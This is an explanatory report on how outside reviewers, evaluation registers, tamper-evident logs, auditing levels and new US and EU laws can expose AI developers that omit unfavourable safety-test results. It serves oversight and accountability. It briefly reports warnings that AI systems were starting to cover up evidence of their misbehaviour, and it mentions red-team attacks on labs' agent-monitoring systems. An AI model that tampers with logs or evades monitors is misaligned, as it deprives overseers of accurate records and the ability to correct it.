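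Under the terms described in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who disagrees with her managers would then lose her privacy when she needs it, and might never have that conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

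The other three assessments are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader assessment. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and, according to Zvi, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to describe what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff work under. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings.

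Critics say this breaks Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Zvi adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who regard the terms as a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and Zvi worries that the dismissals will discourage other employees from talking. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The assessors have deeper access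 than outsiders usually had before, but less than an employee has.

The main agreements of 2026 differ most in what the reviewers may tell readers about the limits on them:

| Review | How the company could limit what appeared | What the reviewers could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March | Veto the review or redact sensitive information | That there were redactions |
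| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | Leave silently or redact its own non-public information | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, summer | Keep the full report private and redact the summary | Only that they could not disclose redactions |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | Redact narrow categories of information | That they disagree with a redaction |
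| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, November | Redact any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Redact confidential information or decline to confirm what staff said | How this affects the conclusions |

### Secrets that are also evidence

Developers have a serious case for limiting what reviewers publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as computing power and training details, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show evaluators the information and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish went further in defending the November redactions, arguing that the details would worsen the risks METR was worried about if they helped other developers go faster.

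Companies also fear that evaluators will carry what they learn to rivals. Reuters reported that companies were discussing whether to have employees watch embedded teams at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. An engineer may be less candid with evaluators when a colleague is in the room. And because only a few dozen organisations do this work, the ban would leave each developer with fewer qualified reviewers and make comparisons between developers harder.

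The evaluators' main reply is that companies' trade secrets are often the evidence needed to assess risk. In a study of how fast a company's research is speeding up, the causes of the speed-up are both the most valuable trade secret and the best guide to whether it will continue. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that conclusions alone are not enough because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

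The November study supports her. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Other experts, who couldn't see the evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

Trade secrecy does conflict with a reviewer's freedom to publish, but the conflict is fairly narrow. Trade secrets can justify removing a figure for computing power, but not stopping a reviewer from saying that the figure is missing, that a conclusion depended on it, or that the reviewer disagrees with its removal. There are exceptions, since METR found that it could not clearly describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what they concealed.

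### Making the limits visible

METR addressed much of this problem in November with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table works better than visible redactions, because a reviewer who expects a sentence to be redacted may never write it. Reviewers could also say whether the missing evidence made them more or less worried. This would tell readers whether to be more or less concerned and would reveal little about the company's methods.

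The simplest way to keep companies from withdrawing unnoticed is to name the participants at the start and give an expected publication date. People would then notice if a company dropped out, as they would have noticed if METR's review of Opus 4.6 had never come out. Some companies might refuse to join on those terms. A reviewer could instead publish only how many companies began and how many finished, though with so few frontier developers, people would probably guess who had left.

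Evaluators can also publish the conditions they worked under. Several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that covers working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's disclosure about its test of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, and according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment, so readers of the disclosure know to treat a clean result with some caution.

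### Paying for the review

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its first announced embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward, because Zvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

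METR has gone further to avoid this problem. It relies on donations, does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Gyges (2026) still argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one. He notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also points to social ties between METR's staff and AI company employees, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. But Robin Bloomfield, the safety engineer behind Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have usually crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

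A fund that developers pay into but do not control could choose the reviewer and pay the fee, which would help reviewers that need the income. It would help METR less, because METR needs access more than fees, and a developer can withhold access no matter who pays. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that this is why the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

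## Registering, keeping and auditing evaluation records

An evaluator who is based inside the company and free to publish anything can still report only what she finds. If nobody tells her about the tenth hacking run and it isn't in the documents she receives, she has to discover it from traces it left elsewhere. Accountants and medical researchers have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers, with mixed success.

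### How financial auditors look for what is missing

A company that publishes accounts implicitly makes several claims about them, which auditors call assertions. One is that the recorded transactions happened. Another, called completeness, is that the accounts include every transaction they should.

Auditors test these two claims in opposite directions. To check that a purchase happened, an auditor picks it from the accounts and asks for the invoice. This test cannot find a bill that the company left out, however many purchases she picks. To find one, she has to start from records outside the accounts, such as the warehouse's delivery notes, and trace them to the accounts. She may also check payments made in the weeks after the financial year ended. If the company paid in January for goods that arrived in December, the debt should have been in December's accounts.

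Delivery notes are useful to an auditor because the person who signs them usually doesn't care how profitable the company looks. If the notes are numbered, the auditor can also see that 212 is missing between 211 and 213 and ask about it.

Most checks on AI safety cases, such as rerunning published tests, start from what the safety case reports and verify it. To test completeness, a reviewer would need a separate record of the evaluations that were run, and would have to trace each one to the safety case, as an auditor traces delivery notes to the accounts.

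Auditors also ask senior managers to sign a letter stating, among other things, that they have given the auditors all relevant records and that the accounts include every transaction. This is called a representation letter. If the managers refuse to sign, the auditors normally can't give the accounts a clean opinion. But under auditing standards, the letter can't replace other evidence. It mainly makes a named person responsible for a false answer, which gives that person a reason to check with others before signing. METR's assurance checklist works in much the same way, and neither document can expose a run the signer has never heard of.

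Financial auditors concentrate on errors large enough to affect a reader's decision, so a missing invoice for a few pounds seldom matters. The comparison with accounting fails here because a missing hacking run might have used only a few pounds' worth of computing time and could still defeat the whole safety case.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They specify in advance how they will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards they submit the results, along with raw data that the FDA's own statisticians use to check the analysis. The FDA therefore has a list of the trials before anyone knows their results.

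In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) checked the medical journals against the FDA's records. They searched for a published article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. If they couldn't find one, they wrote to the manufacturer.

| The FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
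|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to favour the drug being tested. According to the FDA, only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) did. The drugs still beat a placebo in the complete data, but their average effect was 32% larger in the journals.

In each of the 11 trials in the "as if positive" column, the result that the researchers had named in advance as the main one was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine of the 11 articles left out the main result altogether.

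Careful reading of the journals would not have exposed any of this. Turner and colleagues point out that none of the many statistical tests for selective reporting is known to detect it or rule it out reliably. They needed an outside list to find the missing trials, and even then they could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the articles or journals had rejected them.

### What happened after registration became a rule

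ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of clinical trials, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before it starts if they want to publish it. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to post their results.

Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much. But the newer trials were about three times as large, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

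One of the four drugs, vilazodone, accounts for five unpublished trials, all negative. The paper's list of trials gives no public registry number for any of them, possibly because they started before the rules applied. Vilazodone's other two trials were positive and published, and both have registry numbers. Someone relying on public registers would therefore have seen two successes and no failures.

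Many clinical trial sponsors ignore the legal duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, found that compliance was poor and not improving, and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. Sponsors reported only 41% of trials on time (*More than half of United States clinical trials fail to comply*, Cardiac Interventions Today, 2020), or 64% when late reports are included (*Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*, InSight+). Universities, hospitals and government bodies broke the rules far more often than companies, even though companies have more money at stake, so much of the missing evidence is probably due to neglect.

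A legal mandate to report results may still help without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of 1,091 trials, while another study had found a rate of 77% among trials under a legal mandate. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Researchers can also evade a register while appearing to use it. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* found that only 68 of 136 registered trials had been registered before they began. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work reporting that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results.

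Some researchers register one measurement and publish another. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Although they accepted any change that the article declared, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies, and there were on average more than five undeclared new outcomes per trial. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

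*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined data on 6,314 studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had changed at least one main outcome between registration and publication. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, the most common major change was to when researchers measured the outcome. An AI developer could make the same kind of change by registering a hacking exercise with a ten-hour limit and reporting how far the model got after one hour.

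A register does little to expose selective reporting unless somebody compares it with the published report. This comparison took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial. The 2023 review mentions an experiment in which journals sent peer reviewers the registered plans, but this made no detectable difference to the number of discrepancies.

### A register for AI evaluations

AI developers have barely started to pre-register safety evaluations, which means fixing a plan before seeing the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls the practice "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It also found that the choice of scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect of scaffolding on safety.

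*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register four things before they decide whether to deploy a model: the kinds of harm they will test for, how rare a failure the tests should be able to detect, how they will choose the test cases, and what results would settle the decision. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an earlier record, a timestamped plan that test designers write before they build the test and that includes their grounds for excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that academic reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. The same question would expose a company that had tried ten combinations of prompts and tools, if it answered truthfully.

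These proposals mostly concern the plan for a single study. A reader who wants to know whether a company ran six tests or twelve needs a register of all of them. For the cyberattack claim, each entry might look like this:

| What the company records | When | Why it matters for the tenth run |
|---|---|---|
| A number and date | Before the test | Deleting the entry leaves a gap |
| The model version, prompts, tools and number of attempts | Before | The company can't easily call the setup unrealistic after planning it |
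| The result that would count against the safety claim | Before | A break-in counted as a bad result before anyone saw one |
| Grounds for discarding a run | Before | A password left in a text file is a valid reason only if the rule covers clean runs too |
| Whether the test is planned, finished, stopped or cancelled, and why | Throughout | A company that stops a test after an alarming start has to explain why |
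| Where the raw outputs are | After | Someone else can check what the model did |
| Where the result appeared, or why it did not | After | An auditor can trace the entry to the safety case |

The company also has to keep the raw outputs, including those from runs that crashed. An auditor can't check a register entry such as "discarded, tool failure" if the company has deleted the log. With the log, the auditor might find that the tool failed in the first minute, or that the model had taken over two machines before the tool failed.

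### How a log can show a deletion

A company that controls its own register could remove an embarrassing entry. It can make such removals detectable with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. With a good hash, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

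In an append-only log, people may add entries but not alter old ones. To enforce this, the software calculates the fingerprint of each entry from its text and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the text of entry *n*, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous entry's fingerprint, the two bars mean the two are joined, and *H* is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

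Suppose the company logs twelve tests, sends the twelfth fingerprint to an auditor, and later deletes entry ten. If it leaves the other entries alone, the fingerprint on entry eleven no longer matches what comes before it. The company could recalculate the last two fingerprints to make the log look consistent, but the log would then end in a different fingerprint from the one the auditor has.

The auditor needs its own copy of the final fingerprint, because a company that keeps the only copy can rewrite the whole log. If the company sends a fingerprint on the last day of each month, it has until then to erase a bad result from the 3rd without being detected. Sending one automatically every hour would leave much less time to do this.

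If an engineer never logged the tenth test, however, the log has eleven entries and every fingerprint still matches. The calculation shows only that nobody has changed the log since the company sent the fingerprint, not that the log was complete or accurate then. An engineer could also run tests privately first, then register only those she knows will come out clean.

AI systems, as well as people, may tamper with logs. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect the tools that record what their AI systems do as strictly as they protect their critical security systems. A developer that uses AI agents to help run its tests would have to prevent those agents from editing the register.

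### Twelve tests and six results

To find tests that nobody logged, an auditor has to compare the register with records that other people or machines made for other purposes. Accountants call this reconciliation. In the example of the company that runs twelve tests and publishes six clean ones, the missing six might have left several kinds of trace:

| What the company did with the other six tests | Where an auditor could find them |
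|---|---|
| Registered them but left them out of the report | The register |
| Registered them and later deleted the entries | The mismatch with the auditor's fingerprint |
| Ran them on its own computers without registering them | Logs of computing jobs that used the model |
| Paid a contractor to run them | Contracts, invoices and payments |
| Ran them informally on an engineer's account | Usage records, or interviews with people who saw the results |

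If every registered test carries the number of its computing job, software can match the two lists in minutes and leave the auditor with the jobs that match nothing. But most of those will be ordinary work, and a job log might record only that someone used the model for forty minutes. Suppose there are 1,000 such jobs, six of which are the missing tests, and the auditor has time to examine 100 chosen at random. Her chance of finding at least one of the six is

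$$1 - \binom{994}{100} \Big/ \binom{1000}{100} \approx 47\%$$

If she examines 300, the chance rises to 88%. If only one test is missing, as with the tenth hacking run, the chances are 10% and 30%. She can improve these odds by choosing jobs that used hacking tools or that ran in the days before someone changed the safety case. Her interviews also become more useful, because she can ask a particular engineer about a specific job on a specific afternoon.

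Even an imperfect search for omitted results can restore much of the trust lost to suspicion. The reader who saw a 10% chance that the company had picked six tests from twelve put the probability of danger at 0.83%, compared with 0.17% under complete trust. If an auditor with a 90% chance of catching such a company finds nothing, that probability falls to about 0.25%. But the reader has to know how reliable the search was, and an auditor who has never tested her methods on planted omissions may not know either.

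### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed proposal for audits of this kind. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a report on one well-behaved model could be correct and still mislead people if the company uses a riskier model internally. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor checked and how much she had to take on trust. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

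| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an ordinary interface, written statements from the company, some internal information | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
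| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models, detailed logs with cryptographic protection, internal safety discussions, all relevant staff | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, short-notice inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

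Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties, and think governments might need it to check an agreement between the United States and China. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but they do not expect a very sceptical reader to rely on it when the stakes are very high.

Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when they wrote. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1, which some existing reviews had already reached, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

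According to the proposal, an AAL-2 audit can detect a company that reports only its favourable test results. That is plausible if the company has been careless, because an auditor who samples the testing logs may find some of the six missing tests. But if the company removes those tests from the logs it hands over, sampling won't find them, because it relies on the logs being complete. Auditors at this level also repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, which would confirm the six clean results again.

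AAL-3 gives auditors the authority to look anywhere, so a good auditor could do the whole reconciliation. In the proposal's example of a successful AAL-3 audit, though, auditors track computing use just closely enough to confirm that the company made no secret training run above an agreed size. A hacking test uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of a large training run, so a company could hide thousands of tests below that threshold. Brundage and colleagues list small hidden jobs and selective disclosure among the things that only AAL-4 would detect.

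They call the underlying difficulty the completeness problem. It is hard to prove, for example, that nobody has carried a model out of a data centre on a USB stick or switched off a safety feature with a small change. Their suggested remedies include random checks of logs, systematic comparison of public and private documents, protected channels for whistleblowers, and bounties for employees who reveal a serious omission. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. A bounty could help in the case in the fifth row of the table above, where the only trace of a test is in someone's memory.

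### Who would check the auditors

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason not to search thoroughly for missing tests. US lawmakers responded to a similar problem in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would be a private nonprofit, able to pay more than a government agency, but a government would have the final say over its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation if they broke the rules. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. If the second auditor found a tenth run that the first had missed, the oversight body would learn that the first audit was incomplete,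 which readers could not tell from the report.

To keep the industry from controlling this body, the paper proposes that much of its board come from outside both AI and auditing, and that its funding come from several sources. It also suggests that several governments appoint board members, so that no single government can control it. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market it describes, although their proposal would also let someone else inspect their work.

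The proposal doesn't define a good audit. Accountants have had decades to agree on how large an error must be before it matters, but AI auditors don't yet agree on which changes to a system should trigger a new review. Until they do, an oversight body could punish an auditor for skipping a required step, but it would be harder to show that the auditor should have opened a particular log.

### What outsiders tried in 2026

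METR's list of its publications up to 5 November 2026 includes nothing described as an audit of a developer's evaluation register. The nearest entries concern written arguments or monitoring software. In October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and in November it published a review of the section on automated research. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood found more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during their visit that summer.

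Those attacks matter for record-keeping because an auditor can't rely on a log if an agent can get around the system that writes it. But the reviewers were looking for ways past the monitoring, not for tests missing from a safety case. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could probably check for missing tests on a small scale, since its access is close to that of the company's own risk assessors. It could take one capability, such as hacking, ask for every job that tested it over three months, and publish how many of those tests appear in the company's documents.

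### Too many informal tests

Engineers run too many informal tests to register every one. If 200 engineers each ran ten a day, they would produce about 500,000 in a working year. ClinicalTrials.gov took 24 years to collect that many studies, according to figures in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Reproducibility* (2025), which supports compulsory pre-registration for AI research, also acknowledges that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

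The usual solution is to have software log every job automatically and have people write register entries only for tests that might inform a safety decision. US law similarly limits the duty to register and report medical research. Most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, including the earliest trials of new drugs, fall outside that duty. A company could still cite an unregistered result if it labelled the result exploratory.

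If companies must register formal tests but not informal ones, people have an incentive to classify tests in whichever way suits them. An engineer could try a hacking exercise informally and register the "real" test only if the trial went well. The automatic logs would record the earlier attempt, so a company that relies on a registered exercise should have to list any informal runs of it. That would be much less work than registering everything, and it would cover the case where selective reporting does the most harm.

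### Secrets in the records

Complete records of hacking tests would contain working attacks and trade secrets. Arms inspectors have long had to work around a similar conflict between proof and secrecy.

A company could register its test plans without making them public. It would publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of each plan, with random characters added to the plan first so that nobody could guess it from the fingerprint, and show the plan itself to an auditor. The auditor could confirm that nobody had rewritten the plans afterwards, and outsiders would learn how many tests the company had registered. That number is most of what a reader would need to tell whether a company that reported six tests had really run twelve. A company could inflate the number with trivial tests, so the auditor would also have to say how many were serious.

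For more sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest splitting the records among several auditors and letting them read the records only on the company's premises. In the longer term, they hope for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. This method is still too slow for practical use at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a different technology that protects both the tester's questions and the developer's model, but only on small systems that nobody uses commercially.

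Auditors can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous records on the developer's own machines, where the auditor can read them without taking copies.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

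If a strict register requires a company to record every bad result, the company may run fewer and easier tests to avoid finding any. Readers might then trust the records more than they should because they are complete.

Drug companies face the same temptation, but they can't sell a new drug in the United States without trials that satisfy the FDA. AI developers can often release a model without passing any particular test. A register would work better if someone other than the developer chose a list of required tests, because any test the developer avoided would then appear as a blank entry. Auditors could also run their own tests, as they do even at AAL-1.

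Keeping bad results confidential would make testing less risky for the company. An engineer will be more willing to try a difficult hacking exercise if only the auditor and a few managers will see the result than if newspapers will report it. But the public would then depend on the auditor to say when a result mattered, and on a contract or law that allowed her to.

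## What the law requires developers to keep, disclose and have audited

Contracts and company policy used to determine almost entirely what records an AI developer kept and who could see them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on this. The same five questions apply to each law: what a developer must record, how long it must keep the record, who may see it, whether regulators can punish a misleading omission, and who can safely report one.

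Suppose a developer gives its model a strong prompt and good tools, and the model breaks into a company network without human help. The developer reruns the exercise with a weaker prompt and fewer attempts. This time the model fails, and the developer reports only the second run.

| Law | Who has duties under it | When they begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
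| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with yearly revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same developers | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largely the same developers | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors and the state agency that oversees them | Criteria by January 2028; registration by January 2029 |

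A Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail of the EU AI Act. Companies can sign its Safety and Security chapter and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

The three state laws on developers share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes them as a common regulatory template. All three concern "catastrophic risk". California and Illinois define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight", so a model that helps a human hacker seems to fall outside that clause, although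 expert help with a biological weapon is covered. The company with ten hacking runs could therefore probably mislead readers about how much its model helps attackers without saying anything about catastrophic risk in the legal sense. This gap does not affect the case used here, because the model acted alone.

### Keeping the first run

Under the EU AI Act, developers must document how they tested a model and the results, including those from adversarial testing. The Act does not specify whether they must document every run. The Code of Practice is more specific and requires a company that signs it to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The report must explain how the company elicited the model's abilities and compare scores across test settings. The company must keep its evaluation documentation for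 at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

A signatory would therefore have to keep and report both runs. It would also have trouble defending the second run on its own, because the Code requires elicitation that meets the state of the art and matches what realistic attackers could do. The signatory could still argue that the first run was a pilot or a mistake and so wasn't relevant, but the Code's fairly plain wording would count against that argument.

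California's law has no such rule. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) contains only one duty to retain information, which requires a developer that redacts part of a document it has to publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that described the first run in its report and redacted the description would have to keep that passage, but if it never mentioned the run, it could delete the log immediately without breaking this rule.

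The developer's own promises may fill the gap. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company whose framework promised to keep every test log would break the law by deleting one. But the company writes the framework, and the risk of breaking the law gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

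New York nearly had a stronger rule. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record the tests and results used in their assessments, in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one modelled on California's. Developers must still keep what they redact, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. (Even the original wording had a weakness, since a developer could say that it had not "used" the first run in its assessment.)

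The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires developers to keep the auditor's report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but doesn't require them to keep the test logs the auditor would need to write a good report.

### Who would see it

A signatory should send the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though in some circumstances it can take up to 15 more working days. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the company had hidden the first run completely, the samples would all come from the second, but they could still help because the inputs would show a specialist how weak the prompt was.

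Five samples may easily miss a rare success. If the model broke in on 4 of 200 attempts, five attempts picked at random would include a break-in only about 10% of the time. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to supply any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe enough or the company has looked for evaluators and found none. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from any company covered by the Act, whether or not the company signed the Code. It has also been able to evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. Those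 experts could run the hacking exercise with a strong prompt and might get the alarming result again, even if the developer had deleted the first log.

The public would see much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside these rules.

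The American state laws cover developers' internal use of their models. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. For models they release, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. SB 53 gives nobody outside the company a right to see the material behind a summary. If a developer runs a test twice, it's unclear whether the summary must mention the first run. The developer could say that its assessment consisted of the second run and that the first was only preparation.

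From January 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. The law firm Latham & Watkins says this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published.

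The audit checks whether the developer complied with the main section of the Act, which includes a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor has good legal grounds to ask whether anyone ran the hacking exercise more than once. But the developer need not give her a list of its tests, so she can find out only if she thinks to ask and a log of the runs exists. The developer can also require her to read the log on its premises and forbid notes or copies, which would leave the only copy with the company she is auditing.

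The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain what information she reviewed. The developer must publish the report within 30 days with "appropriate redactions". State officials may not see much more than the public does, because one clause gives them access to the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted version in their possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests that they could sometimes have one.

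New York's original RAISE Act required annual audits and gave officials unredacted access to the developer's safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not require third-party audits.

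California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) will have a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) will bar unregistered auditors from checking the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law.

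The most useful provision for finding missing evidence is in AB 1405, which requires a registered auditor's report to describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor. If the developer refused to show her its testing logs, she would have to record the refusal. She must also keep the documentation behind her findings for at least ten years. However, the report goes to the company that hired her, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it.

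### When leaving something out is illegal

California's SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Illinois uses the same wording, and New York follows California's approach. None of the three laws specifies whether an omission can make a statement misleading.

Suppose the developer writes, "In our hacking exercise, the model failed to enter the network." That is true of the second run, but California's Attorney General could argue that it is a half-truth, because a reader will assume that the developer tried hard and got no other result. The Attorney General would have a much easier case if the developer wrote, "We have seen no sign that the model can break into a network by itself," so a company with good lawyers will prefer the first sentence.

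US securities law addresses omissions more explicitly. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable if its registration statement "omitted to state a material fact" needed to keep the rest from misleading investors. If a developer hid a test result that mattered to the value of its shares, people who bought them might have a clearer legal claim than people at risk from the model.

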